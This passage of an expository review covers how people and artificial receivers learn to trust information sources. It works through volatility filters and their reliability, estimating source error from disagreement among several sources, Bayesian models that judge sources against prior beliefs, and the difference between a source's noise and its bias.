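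Patients and people at high risk changed how often they took advice less between the two phases than controls did, yet in the model the patients perceive growing volatility. This may be partly because the model's rule for turning beliefs into choices makes choices more random as the estimated volatility rises. Random choices reduce the difference in advice-taking between a phase in which advice is good and one in which it isn't. A high $m_3$ could therefore reflect noisy choices as well as fast learning, and we can't determine from this study alone how much each contributes.

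The filter also can't easily separate evidence that seems too precise from beliefs that are too vague, although both feature in theories of delusion. In its equations, the precision of a right-or-wrong outcome follows from the estimated accuracy and has no free parameter of its own. Hauke and colleagues took a high $\omega$ as a sign of overly precise evidence, but $\omega$ works by making the belief about fidelity less precise.

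### How stable are the estimates?

If these parameters describe how a particular person trusts, they should be similar when the person repeats the task. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, tested 39 healthy people twice, two weeks apart, using the same task and models and some of the same data. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when each person's scores are identical both times and close to 0 when the scores don't reflect stable differences between people.

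Most of the parameters scored below 0.5, which the researchers class as poor. Decision noise had the highest score of the parameters, at 0.56. The coupling $\kappa$ between volatility and fidelity scored only 0.04, though this rose to 0.40 without a few influential participants. Simple measures scored little better, at 0.61 for how often participants chose the more likely option and below 0.5 for how often they took advice.

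To find out why, Karvelis and colleagues generated artificial choices from known parameter values and checked whether the fitting procedure could recover them. The correlation between the known and recovered values was 0.96 for $\omega$ but only 0.44 for $\kappa$. The poor score for $\kappa$ is therefore partly due to the measurement. For $\omega$, the participants must have behaved differently on the two occasions, perhaps because of mood, motivation or a new strategy. In the second session they also expected a more helpful adviser and relied on the advice more, but this average shift explained very little of the disagreement between sessions.

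These findings make it risky to treat a fitted volatility belief as a stable trait. They also weaken the diagnostic reading of the psychosis study. The drifting model, which had described patients but not controls, was now the better model for healthy people too, although the evidence from their first session was inconclusive. Karvelis and colleagues note that a group difference in $m_3$ could still be real if the true effect is very large. At the group level, estimated fidelity was higher when participants said the adviser was helpful than when they said the adviser was misleading. So the task can show how people in general respond to a changing adviser, even though it measures one person's trust poorly.

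### From people to artificial agents

The filter describes human behaviour well, but this does not imply that it is well calibrated, since it also fits people's mistakes. If a designer built it into an artificial agent with the participants' typical $\zeta$ of 2.8, the agent would treat every adviser as nearly three times as precise as the adviser's record justified.

Even with better parameters, the filter is well calibrated only if sources change roughly as it assumes, in many small steps. Suppose B's accuracy suddenly drops from 90 to 10 percent, a fall of 4.4 in log-odds. For a receiver that expects steps with a variance of 0.01, this is a move of 44 standard deviations. The volatility level will speed up the receiver's learning only after enough errors have accumulated. A long quiet period makes the problem worse because it lowers the volatility estimate and makes the receiver more certain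 that B is reliable. A source planning a betrayal would want both effects. A model with a small fixed probability of an abrupt switch would suit sources that change suddenly better, but it would produce more false alarms about steady ones.

After every choice, the experiments also showed participants which card had won or what the partner had done, even if they had rejected the advice or invested nothing. An artificial agent may not get this feedback. The filter needs the outcome on every trial to compute $\delta_1$, and everything it learns about fidelity and volatility depends on $\delta_1$.

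## Estimating a source's precision when the truth is never observed

A jury has to decide how much to trust a witness without ever learning what really happened. A receiver in that position has only the reports and its prior beliefs.

### One source and no other evidence

Suppose B says every day which of two boxes holds an object, and it says "left" on 62 percent of days. Let $b$ be the share of days on which the object really is on the left, and $p$ the probability that B names the right box. The share of "left" reports should then be

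$$b\,p + (1-b)(1-p).$$

The object may be in the left-hand box 62 percent of the time and B never wrong ($b = 0.62$, $p = 1$), or the object may always be in that box and B wrong 38 percent of the time ($b = 1$, $p = 0.62$). Intermediate values such as $b = 0.7$ and $p = 0.8$ fit equally well. More reports will only make A surer that B reports "left" 62 percent of the time. Statisticians call a quantity like $p$ unidentifiable, because different values of it predict exactly the same data.

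The same problem arises with distances. If B's readings have a variance of 10, the distance itself may have a variance of 9 and B's noise a variance of 1, or the other way round. B's precision is 1 in the first case and 0.11 in the second.

The order of the reports can help, but only if A knows something about how the world changes. Suppose the distance takes a random walk with steps of variance 1, and B adds independent noise of variance 4 to each reading. The change between successive readings then has a variance of 9 (one step plus two lots of noise). A perfect source would produce changes of the same size if the distance moved in steps of variance 9. But B's noise also gives successive changes a covariance of −4, because a reading that is too high raises the change before it and lowers the change after it. The perfect source's changes would have a covariance of 0, so A can tell the two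 apart. This works only because B's errors are independent from one reading to the next. If a fault in B's instrument drifts as slowly as the distance does, A will mistake the drift for movement in the distance.

To get further, A needs a substitute for the truth. It can use agreement among several sources, or it can use its own beliefs.

### Three sources and their disagreements

Suppose B, C and D each estimate the same distance and report the result to A. When A subtracts one report from another, the true distance cancels, leaving the difference between the two errors. If the errors are independent and average zero, the variance of that difference is the sum of the two error variances.

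With only two sources, A again cannot tell how precise each one is. If the disagreement between B and C has a variance of 5, their error variances may be 1 and 4, or 4 and 1, or 2.5 each. If A assumes that neither source's errors depend on the distance, it can identify the noisier source, because that source's reports will vary more overall. But a cautious source can easily violate this assumption by pulling its reports towards the average distance, which makes them vary less without making them any more accurate.

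A third source gives A three disagreements for three unknowns. Suppose their variances are 5 for B and C, 10 for B and D, and 13 for C and D:

$$v_B + v_C = 5, \qquad v_B + v_D = 10, \qquad v_C + v_D = 13.$$

Adding the two equations that contain $v_B$ and subtracting the third leaves $2v_B$, so

$$v_B = \frac{5 + 10 - 13}{2} = 1, \qquad v_C = \frac{5+13-10}{2} = 4, \qquad v_D = \frac{10+13-5}{2} = 9.$$

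A should give the three channels precisions of 1, 0.25 and 0.11. Engineers use this calculation to rate atomic clocks when they have no better clock to check them against. Cruder measures of agreement hide most of the difference between sources. B's average disagreement with the other two is 7.5 and D's is 11.5, which would make B look only about one and a half times as precise as D, when it is nine times as precise.

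These estimates assume that the sources' errors are independent. If C and D share part of their errors, with a covariance of 3, their disagreement shrinks from 13 to 7. The same formulas now give error variances of 4 for B, 1 for C and 6 for D. B is still the best source, but A will rate it at a quarter of C's precision, because the shared errors make C and D agree more closely. An error common to all three sources cancels from every difference, so A cannot detect it.

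The method also needs far more data than checking does. With normally distributed errors, A's estimate of $v_B$ has a variance of $51/n$ after $n$ rounds, compared with $2/n$ if A could see the true distance. After 20 rounds the standard error is 1.6, which is larger than $v_B$ itself, so the estimate can easily be negative.

### The same idea for categories

Dawid and Skene (1979) worked out a version for categories in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were thinking of medical records in which several clinicians had answered the same question about a patient and nobody knew the right answer. Their procedure alternates between guessing the truth and rating the sources:

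1. Make a first guess about the truth in each case, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as the truth and count how often each source gave each report in each state. The counts give one likelihood matrix per source, and an estimate of how common each state is.
3. Use those matrices and Bayes' rule to compute a new belief about every case.
4. Return to step 2, dividing each count among the states according to the new beliefs, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

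Step 2 is the counting rule that active-inference agents use when they have only inferred the state, but Dawid and Skene recount the whole record after each revision, so an early wrong guess doesn't leave permanent counts in the wrong column.

Suppose there are 1,000 rounds with two equally common boxes. B is right 90 percent of the time, C 80 percent and D 70 percent, and each source is equally accurate for both boxes. A doesn't know these accuracies and sees only who disagreed with whom. The table follows A's belief that the majority is right, using the average numbers of rounds.

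| Who disagreed with the other two | Rounds | First guess | After one pass | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 510 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B | 110 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| C | 150 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| D | 230 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Majority voting puts the accuracies of B, C and D at 0.89, 0.85 and 0.77, which is too high for C and D. The next pass gives 0.88, 0.82 and 0.72, and the estimates eventually settle at the true values of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. At first, A counted every round in which B disagreed with both C and D as B's mistake. Once the estimates have settled, A treats B as almost as likely to be right as wrong in such a round.

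In this symmetric case there is a shortcut, and it exposes a second solution. Write $m = 2p - 1$ for each source, so that $m$ is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for a guesser and −1 for one that is always wrong. For any two sources with independent errors, the share of rounds in which they agree minus the share in which they disagree equals the product of their $m$'s. From the table, the products are 0.48 for B and C, 0.32 for B and D, and 0.24 for C and D. Therefore

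$$m_B^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64, \qquad m_B = \pm 0.8.$$

The positive root gives B an accuracy of 0.9 and the negative root gives it 0.1. If A takes the negative root for B, it must also take it for C and D, which gives them accuracies of 0.2 and 0.3, and it must reverse its belief about every round. All the sources then mostly name the empty box, and the reports have the same probability as under the positive root. With nine locations there are 362,880 ways to relabel the states, and all of them fit the reports equally well.

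No amount of agreement can rule out the mirror solution, so A has to assume that the sources are better than chance. Starting from a majority vote makes this assumption implicitly. In the two-box case, A needs to assume this about only one source, because the products are positive and all three $m$'s therefore have the same sign. That source can be A's own eyesight, provided that A did not learn to see from the others.

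When accuracy can differ between boxes, two sources are again too few, because A has five unknowns (two accuracies for each source and how common each box is) and only three independent frequencies to estimate them from. With three sources, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies. A third source that only guesses doesn't help, because its $m$ is zero and the shortcut becomes zero divided by zero. Independence can also fail without any contact between the sources. If fog makes some rounds harder for everyone, the sources will err together on those rounds and A will overrate them.

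Iyengar (2026), in *Trust via Reputation of Conviction*, defines trust in terms of agreement. A source's "conviction" on a claim is the probability that its verdict matches the consensus independent sources reach after also considering what the source contributed. This last condition protects a lone discoverer. A source that contradicts everyone today keeps a high conviction if the others come to agree after examining its evidence, whereas a simple count of agreements would give it a low score. The condition helps only when the report contains something to examine, such as a proof or a repeatable measurement, which the bare word "left" does not. Iyengar accepts that even an unlimited consensus can differ from the truth if all available ways of perceiving share a systematic error, and that surveys of sources depend on the sources not colluding.

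### Judging a source by what one already believes

With a single source, A can compare a report only with its own opinion. Formal epistemologists, who study rational belief with mathematical models, have examined this method closely. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, a simulation model, illustrates it with a witness who says the earth is flat. The listener should become slightly more confident that the earth is flat and trust the witness much less.

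*Bayesian Epistemology* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) gives a simple model in which a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and says yes or no at random. Suppose A gives a claim a probability of 0.1, thinks B is reliable with probability 0.5, and expects an unreliable source to say yes half the time. A reliable source says yes only if the claim is true, so the probability that B is reliable and says yes is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The probability that B is unreliable and says yes is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If B says yes, A's trust in B therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. The claim must be true if B is reliable and still has a probability of 0.1 if B is unreliable, so its overall probability rises to (0.05 + 0.1 × 0.25)/0.30 = 0.25.

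People also seem to reason in both directions. *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues) describes models of this kind as assuming that a message's content and its source's reliability inform each other. An experiment in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018) supports Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their trust.

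Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, lets accuracy take any value $x$ from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). A holds a distribution $\tau(x)$ over these values, with mean $M$. If A gives the claim a probability $h$ and B affirms it, A updates both:

$$h' = \frac{hM}{hM + (1-h)(1-M)}, \qquad \tau'(x) \propto \tau(x)\,\big[x h + (1-x)(1-h)\big].$$

When $h$ is below one half, the bracket is larger for small $x$, so a report that A finds improbable shifts its trust downwards.

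Suppose the claim is true and B is always right, but A starts with $h = 0.1$. A's initial probability density over B's accuracy rises linearly as accuracy goes from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.67. B repeats the true claim five times, and A treats each repetition as a new observation. The table also shows a second receiver that starts with the same beliefs but keeps the full joint distribution over the claim and B's accuracy.

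| Reports heard | Olsson's agent: belief | Olsson's agent: trust | Joint model: belief | Joint model: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Olsson's agent moves towards the truth for the first two reports and then away from it. After the second report, its trust in B is below one half, so it takes B to be wrong more often than right and treats every later true report as evidence against the claim. After five reports, it is further from the truth than when it started. This can't happen to the Bovens and Hartmann agent, because the worst source its model allows is a random one.

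The joint model does better because it represents the link between belief in the claim and trust in B. If the claim is true, B has been right every time and is probably excellent, whereas if it is false, B has been wrong every time, which was less likely from the start. Olsson's agent loses this link because it stores belief and trust separately after each report. After ten reports, the joint model assigns the claim a probability of 0.55, and its trust in B is rising again.

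### How well does it work?

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested Olsson's agent in a simulation where they knew the truth. The agent started out considering the claim equally likely to be true or false, with an average trust of two thirds, and then received ten reports on the claim from one source. They varied the source's real accuracy from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. They compared the agent with one whose trust stayed at two thirds and with an ideal one that knew the source's accuracy.

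An agent that updated its trust ended up with beliefs hardly more accurate than those of an agent that kept its trust fixed. Neither agent coped with sources that were usually wrong, although Olsson's model can represent them. An agent that starts with an even belief has no reason to doubt the first report, so it believes it and then judges later reports by whether they agree with that belief. It therefore can't tell a source that consistently lies from one that consistently tells the truth. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call some of the results for this model "disastrous".

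The method did much better when the agent began with accurate background knowledge. Hahn and colleagues also varied how often claims were true and gave the agent that frequency as its starting belief. When the frequency was near 0 or 1, the agent's trust after ten reports was close to the source's real accuracy. An agent that can't observe the truth can therefore judge a source against its own beliefs, if those beliefs are informative and correct.

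### Correct conduct or entrenched error?

The obvious defence of expectation-based trust is that Bayes' rule requires it. If A has good grounds for giving a claim a probability of 0.1, then a source that affirms the claim is probably mistaken, and an agent that didn't lower its trust in that source would be ignoring evidence. In the same way, we conclude that a thermometer reading 50 degrees in a snowstorm is broken without checking a second one.

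The defence doesn't cover the whole reversal in the table, because part of it comes from Olsson's shortcut. But an exact Bayesian can also come to distrust a source that is always right, if the source speaks about many different things. Suppose B makes ten true statements on ten unrelated questions, and A had given each of them a probability of 0.1. Because the questions are unrelated, B's consistency doesn't support any single claim. For each statement, a source of accuracy $x$ would have contradicted A with probability $0.9 - 0.8x$, and the product of ten such factors heavily favours a low $x$. With the same starting distribution as before, A's trust falls from 0.67 to 0.17. If B then correctly answers an eleventh question, on which A has no opinion, A will conclude with 83 percent confidence that B's answer is false.

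A defender can answer that this run of events should almost never happen if A's probabilities are calibrated. Claims that A rates at 0.1 would then be true one time in ten, and the chance that ten independent ones are all true would be one in ten billion. I think that is right, but A cannot check its calibration without observing outcomes. An overconfident receiver does the same calculation as a well-informed one and is just as sure of the result, but it will discard the source that could have corrected it.

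The same reports can make two careful receivers' beliefs diverge. Henderson and Gebharter (2021), in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show with a Bayesian model that this can happen when people start with different views of how reliable their sources are. In the simplest case, one receiver thinks a source is right 80 percent of the time and the other thinks 30 percent. Both begin undecided about a claim, and after the source reports once that it is true, they give it probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3.

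A few checks can repair much of the damage. If A in the ten-question example later learned the answers to four of the questions and saw that B had been right about all four, its trust in B would recover from 0.17 to about 0.52. A would then no longer treat B's reports as evidence for the opposite of what they say.

### When agents listen to those who agree with them

In groups, a receiver's own beliefs come partly from the sources it is judging. *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* simulates this with agents that read each other's hashtags. Each agent tries to work out which of two ideas is true, but it observes only other agents' posts. The simulation includes no fact about which idea is true, so any certainty the agents reach doesn't correspond to anything outside their own beliefs.

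A parameter $\gamma$, which the paper calls epistemic confirmation bias, sets how strongly agents favour like-minded neighbours as sources. An agent expects a neighbour with the wrong belief to post the hashtag that matches that belief with probability 0.73. For a neighbour with the right belief, the paper's formula gives 0.80 when $\gamma$ is 3 and 0.98 when it is 9. An agent can judge who is right only by its own opinion. The researchers fixed $\gamma$ in advance and suggest that a future version could learn it from each neighbour's record, but in this model that record could still show only how often the neighbour agreed with the agent.

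They first put a single agent between two neighbours who always posted opposite hashtags. With a high $\gamma$, the agent became certain of one idea, most likely the idea of the neighbour it read first. They then linked 15 agents at random, ran each setting 100 times for 100 steps, and measured polarisation as the gap between the highest and lowest final beliefs in the first idea.

The density of the network mattered most. When any two agents had a 20 percent chance of being connected, groups with opposite beliefs could form at every value of $\gamma$, because nothing kept the opinions of unconnected agents together. Denser networks usually reached a consensus, but a high $\gamma$ could leave most runs polarised even with 80 percent of links present. Polarisation also rose, at both low and high $\gamma$, when agents formed habits, becoming more inclined to read a neighbour each time they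 had read that neighbour before.

The effect of expecting neighbours to change their minds is less clear. The researchers predicted that this would prevent division by keeping agents curious about people they disagreed with. In their results, it was associated with more polarisation when $\gamma$ was below about 6.6 and made no visible difference above that, yet their discussion describes it as protective. I would not rely on it to prevent polarisation.

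*Small steps for mankind* (Kastel, Hesp and colleagues, 2023) separates how strongly an agent listens from whom it chooses to hear, which $\gamma$ combines. After each conversation, an agent multiplies the logarithm of the other's expressed opinion by a precision for what others say and adds the result to its own log belief. When two agents who disagreed talked, they kept their own views if this precision was low for both and converged on a shared view if it was high.

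Kastel and colleagues then simulated 50 agents, of which 49 leaned towards the established idea and one firmly held a rival idea. At each step, every agent chose a partner by weighing a preference for hearing its own beliefs confirmed against curiosity about agents whose views it didn't know. The confirmation bias here is in the agent's preferences and doesn't change the precision of what it hears.

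The population split into two camps in all three runs that the paper shows, and which camp was larger depended on the share of agents with a strong confirmation bias. Most agents ended up with the new idea when that share was 15 percent, and most kept the old one when it was 85 percent. The camps were about equal in the remaining run, but the caption gives the share both as 5 percent and as half, so this run is hard to compare with the others. One run per setting is also weak evidence in a model with this much randomness. The ideas are neither true nor false, so the runs show how a belief spreads but not whether curious populations end up with better beliefs.

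Neither group of agents could have used the three-source method to correct itself, because their neighbours' opinions were not independent. Every agent had formed its view by listening to others in the same network. The agents lacked a true signal from outside the group, which *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* proposes adding in future work.

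## Noise and bias: what a precision can and cannot record

A true signal from outside the group would show A when a source is wrong, but what A learns from it still depends on A's model of the source. Bathroom scales that always read 3 kilograms too high are nearly as useful as accurate ones, because their owner can subtract 3. A receiver that learns only a precision cannot represent that offset, so it trusts the readings less but does not correct them.

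### One number for two kinds of error

Suppose B's report of a distance $x$ is $r = x + b + \varepsilon$. The bias $b$ is the same every time, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $v$. The mean squared error is then $b^2 + v$, because the cross term $2b\varepsilon$ averages zero. The same formula applied when B measured from the gate and A from the door.

Suppose A sees the true distance after every report and assumes that B's errors average zero. The precision A learns for B settles at $1/(b^2+v)$, where $b$ is B's bias and $v$ is its noise variance. If the bias is 3 and the noise variance is 1, the precision is 0.1. A source with no bias and a noise variance of 10 would get the same precision, although A should treat the two sources very differently.

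If A's own unbiased estimate of the distance also has a precision of 0.1, A gives it and B's report equal weight, and the combined estimate is too high by 1.5 on average. The low precision reduces the effect of the bias only by reducing the effect of the whole report. If A subtracted 3 from the report first, the correct precision for the report would be 1, and the expected squared error of the combined estimate would fall from 5 to 0.91.

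For a single report, 0.1 is the best weight A can choose without correcting the offset, and A correctly expects its estimate to have an average squared error of 5. But if B reports on the same distance many times, A becomes overconfident. A's model treats all of B's error as noise, which would average out over many reports, so each report makes A more certain even though the bias remains. After 100 reports, A gives them a total precision of 10 and believes that its estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.31, but the estimate is 2.97 too high on average.

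### When the standard has the same bias

So far, A has at least noticed that B's reports are poor. But A will miss this if whatever it uses to check the reports is wrong in the same way.

Suppose the first three metres of A's tape measure have broken off, so it reads 3 metres too high at every distance. B uses a tape with the same fault, and C uses a good one. B and C both make random errors with a variance of 1. B's reports differ from A's measurements only by this noise, so A assigns B a precision of 1. C's reports are 3 metres lower on average, so A assigns C a precision of 0.1. A therefore trusts the biased source ten times as much as the accurate one, and when it combines a report from each, the result is about 2.7 metres too high.

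In this case, learning an offset does further damage. A finds that C's reports are 3 metres below its own measurements and adds 3 metres to each report. Both sources are now 3 metres too high and agree apart from noise, so A gives a pair of reports a total precision of 2. The correction has removed the disagreement between B and C, which was a clue that something was wrong.

The novice lookout who learned to see from other agents' calls was in the same position as A with its broken tape. The standards people use to judge news may also be biased. *Misspecified Model Estimation and Its Impact on Predictions* (2023) models a Republican reader with fixed, mistaken beliefs about familiar outlets, who underestimates the conservative bias of Fox News and overestimates the liberal bias of CNN. If such a reader judged a new website by comparing it with Fox News, a site with the same slant would look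 accurate and a neutral one would look liberal.

*Consensus and Disagreement* (2023), which models people who pool their opinions, notes that a lasting bias may arise because others wrongly believe someone is biased and correct for it. In that model, one-sided errors are worse for the group than errors that average to zero.

### A source that leans one way

When reports are about categories, a bias can make a source more accurate in one state than in another. Even if its average accuracy is good, A can't use that average to decide how to interpret a particular report.

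Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, tested whether people can learn this about a source. Participants played citizens of an alien planet who judged which of two policies, blue or green, was better. Each policy was better half the time. In every round, a news station showed which policy each of five experts had independently endorsed. Participants met four stations in turn and knew only that stations might be more or less informative, or biased.

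| Station | Chance that an expert endorses blue when blue is better | Chance that an expert endorses green when green is better | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opposite | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Blue-biased | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

The blue-biased station's average accuracy is almost as high as the helpful station's, so a receiver that records only accuracy will treat the two nearly the same. At the helpful station, an endorsement of either policy contributes odds of 3 to 1. At the biased station, an endorsement of blue contributes only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1, because its experts often endorse blue even when green is better. An endorsement of green contributes 0.5/0.1, or 5 to 1. The next table gives the resulting probability that blue is better and compares it with the belief of a receiver that records only the station's average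 accuracy of 0.70.

| Experts endorsing blue | Helpful station | Biased station, read correctly | Biased station, read as 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.996 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

When three of the biased station's experts endorse blue, green is probably the better policy. A receiver who follows the majority at this station will choose the better policy 75 percent of the time. One who requires at least four blue endorsements before choosing blue will be right 87 percent of the time, close to the 90 percent possible at the helpful station. So most of the majority-following receiver's loss in accuracy comes from its own model of the station. Lowering the station's precision can't recover that accuracy, because it would bring every belief in the last column closer to 0.5 without moving any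 across it.

In the first experiment, 123 American adults spent 28 rounds with each station and learned after each round which policy had been better. They then judged every possible number of blue endorsements without feedback. On average, they followed the helpful station, gave the random one some weight, but much less, and treated the opposite one's endorsements as evidence against a policy. They also shifted their judgements of the biased station in the right direction. But when three of its experts endorsed blue, participants were on average almost undecided, although the correct belief was 0.19. Most individuals' responses shifted no more for this station than for the other three.

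A lack of data doesn't explain this. Each participant saw about 14 rounds in each state with five experts per round, which gives about 70 endorsements when blue was better and 70 when green was. With that many endorsements, the difference between 0.9 and 0.5 is nearly six times its standard error. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the biased station is the hardest to learn because people have to track two probabilities.

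The second experiment, with 111 people, replaced the truth with a second panel of five experts, each right 75 percent of the time. Participants knew how accurate this panel was. They still distinguished the helpful station from the random one, but they gave the random one substantial weight. The opposite station misled them for the first half of their time with it, and they did worse than chance during that period. For the biased station, the average shift in judgement was indistinguishable from zero.

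An ideal Bayesian learner did almost as well overall with the noisy feedback as with the truth, so the second panel contained enough information. A receiver who knows how common the states are can also detect a lean from the reports alone. Each policy was better half the time, so a source with no lean should endorse blue half the time, but this station did so 70 percent of the time. The receiver can't detect accuracy this way, because the helpful, random and opposite stations all endorsed blue half the time.

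Participants also rated how much they trusted each station. They trusted the helpful one most, the biased one somewhat less, then the random one, and the opposite one least. Yet they rated the opposite station as highly as the random one for improving their decisions, and some rated it very highly. People apparently don't use the word "trust" for a source whose reports they have learned to reverse, even when those reports are informative. For the other three stations, trust ratings rose with the weight participants gave the reports, as expected if trust were a channel precision.

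### Random lies and one-sided learning

Receivers can also be one-sided when their sources are not. In both experiments by Schulz and colleagues, participants initially assumed that stations were helpful. The fitted starting accuracy averaged 0.60 with full feedback and 0.68 with noisy feedback. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026), in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, told participants exactly how often each source lied, so they did not have to guess.

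In the main study, 204 people repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one of which paid out 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. They learned the result of each choice only from a computer agent's report. One agent always told the truth, another did so 75 percent of the time, and a third 50 percent. The lies were random, and an agent was equally likely to lie after a win or a loss. The agents were therefore noisy but not biased, and how often each one told the truth described it completely. Participants earned a bonus based on the true results.

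Participants gave more weight to more truthful agents, as they should. A statistical measure of how much a reported win, rather than a reported loss, encouraged them to repeat a choice was 1.41 for the always truthful agent, 0.49 for the 75 percent agent and 0.25 for the 50 percent agent. The last figure should have been zero, because the reports of an agent that lies half the time carry no information. Participants knew the percentage, but the instructions didn't explain that it made the reports uninformative. An earlier study of 104 people, which presented one pair of machines at a time instead of three interleaved pairs, found no such effect. Vidal-Perez and colleagues suggest that the heavier mental load in the main study made random reports harder to ignore.

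Participants also seemed to learn more from reported wins than from reported losses. The researchers fitted a model that estimates separately how much a reported win raised a machine's appeal and how much a reported loss lowered it. The last two columns are calculated from their estimates.

| Agent tells the truth | Rise after a reported win | Fall after a reported loss | Average | Half the difference |
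|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.83 | 1.25 | 1.54 | 0.29 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.61 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

For the two lying agents, the effect of a reported loss was not significantly different from zero. A mistaken belief about the agents' reliability can't produce this on its own. There are only two possible reports, so if a reported win is more probable from a good machine than from a bad one, a reported loss must be less probable, and both reports are evidence about the machine.

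A habit of repeating the last choice could produce it, even if people learn equally from wins and losses. The habit would add to the effect of a reported win and cancel part of the effect of a reported loss, so the fourth column would measure learning and the fifth would measure habit. The fifth column is nearly the same for all three agents, as it would be if the habit didn't depend on who was reporting. The model already included a separate tendency to repeat choices, though the researchers acknowledge that this control is imperfect.

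The researchers had predicted that people would be more biased towards good news when they could dismiss bad news as a lie. In the main study, the absolute difference between the effects of good and bad news did not vary significantly with truthfulness. As a share of total learning, the difference was larger for the lying agents in both studies. An *eLife* reviewer pointed out in a published review that dividing a constant difference by a smaller total always gives a larger share. In simulations, a model with a repetition habit and no preference for good news reproduced the main study's pattern, but at a smaller size. The paper now calls its support for the prediction equivocal.

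### Is the behaviour non-Bayesian?

Another reviewer disputed the broader conclusion that participants' learning departed from Bayesian principles. The study compared people with two simple Bayesian models, one that used the stated truthfulness of each agent and one that could assign the lying agents a different truthfulness. The competing reinforcement-learning models had extra parameters for good and bad news. The reviewer argued that richer Bayesian models, such as active inference and the hierarchical Gaussian filter, can include habits and emotion and might explain the same choices. An agent with unusual priors and preferences can follow Bayes' rule and still behave in ways that look wrong to an observer.

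In their reply, the researchers replaced "normative" with "ideal" and left richer models to future work because they had no strong idea which one would fit. A third reviewer found the existing comparison strong because it allowed for mistaken beliefs about truthfulness.

A reinforcement learning model described 71 percent of participants better than a Bayesian model that used the stated truthfulness. It described 54 percent better than a Bayesian model that could misjudge truthfulness, which is not significantly more than half. Participants may therefore have learned from the coin-toss agent through ordinary inference, because they thought it was slightly informative.

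Another finding is harder to explain in this way. Participants learned more from the always truthful agent when the previous report about the same pair of machines had come from a less truthful one. Neither Bayesian model predicted this contrast. An active-inference model with habits might fit the choices better overall, but nobody in the exchange fitted one. A framework that can add habits, emotions and unusual preferences can accommodate many results after the fact, so the reviewer's suggestion needs support from a model that predicts this contrast in new data.

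### Giving the bias its own parameter

For a quantity such as distance, the remedy is to give A's model of B an offset as well as a precision:

$$P_A(r \mid x) = \mathcal{N}\big(x + b,\; 1/\pi\big).$$

A learns $b$ from the average of B's errors and $\pi$ from their scatter around that average. It then subtracts its estimate of $b$ from each new report before weighting the report. After $n$ checked reports, the expected squared error of a corrected report is $v(1 + 1/n)$. With a noise variance $v$ of 1 and a bias $b$ of 3, that error is 2 after one check and 1.1 after ten, compared with 10 for an uncorrected report.

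If B has no bias, the correction only adds error, because A is subtracting the average of chance errors in a few reports. After one check, the correction doubles the expected squared error from 1 to 2. A should therefore start with a prior that B's offset is probably near zero, and subtract only part of the average error until it has checked enough reports.

People also subtract only part of an offset, but the shortage of evidence doesn't fully explain why. In *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs* (2025), Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran had 200 participants run an imaginary art gallery. Agencies estimated the selling price of each painting the participants chose. Some agencies' estimates were 3 dollars too high on average, some were 3 dollars too low and some were unbiased, all with a standard deviation of 3 dollars. For 24 rounds, participants saw the true price next to the estimate from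 one of two agencies. Then they chose among new paintings, seeing only the estimates, while their bonus still depended on the true prices.

In the fitted model, participants subtracted 1.90 dollars from the favourable agencies' estimates and added 0.95 to the unfavourable ones', relative to their treatment of unbiased agencies. If each agency provided half of the 24 estimates, the standard error of its average offset was about 0.87 dollars. A Bayesian receiver with a normal prior that matched the real spread of offsets would have corrected by about 2.67 dollars. Because participants corrected by less than this, paintings seemed more valuable when a favourable agency had priced them, and participants chose them again more often. The researchers mention several possible reasons for the under-correction, including a general tendency to believe what one hears and the effort that correction takes.

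Participants who had dealt with a biased agency also tended to see unbiased ones as biased in the opposite direction. Although they had seen true prices for both agencies, they seem to have judged one agency partly by comparison with the other. An artificial receiver would make the same mistake if it learned offsets from the differences between sources.

For categorical reports, an agent can represent bias with a likelihood matrix that has a separate column for each state. The counting rule for active-inference agents already learns such a matrix, so an agent that keeps full counts and sees the true state will learn the station's bias toward blue. An agent that only adjusts an exponent on a symmetric matrix cannot learn this bias, because every exponent gives the same accuracy in both states. The model that Schulz and colleagues fitted to their participants had a separate accuracy for each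 state. With full feedback, it updated the blue accuracy only when blue was better and the green accuracy only when green was better.

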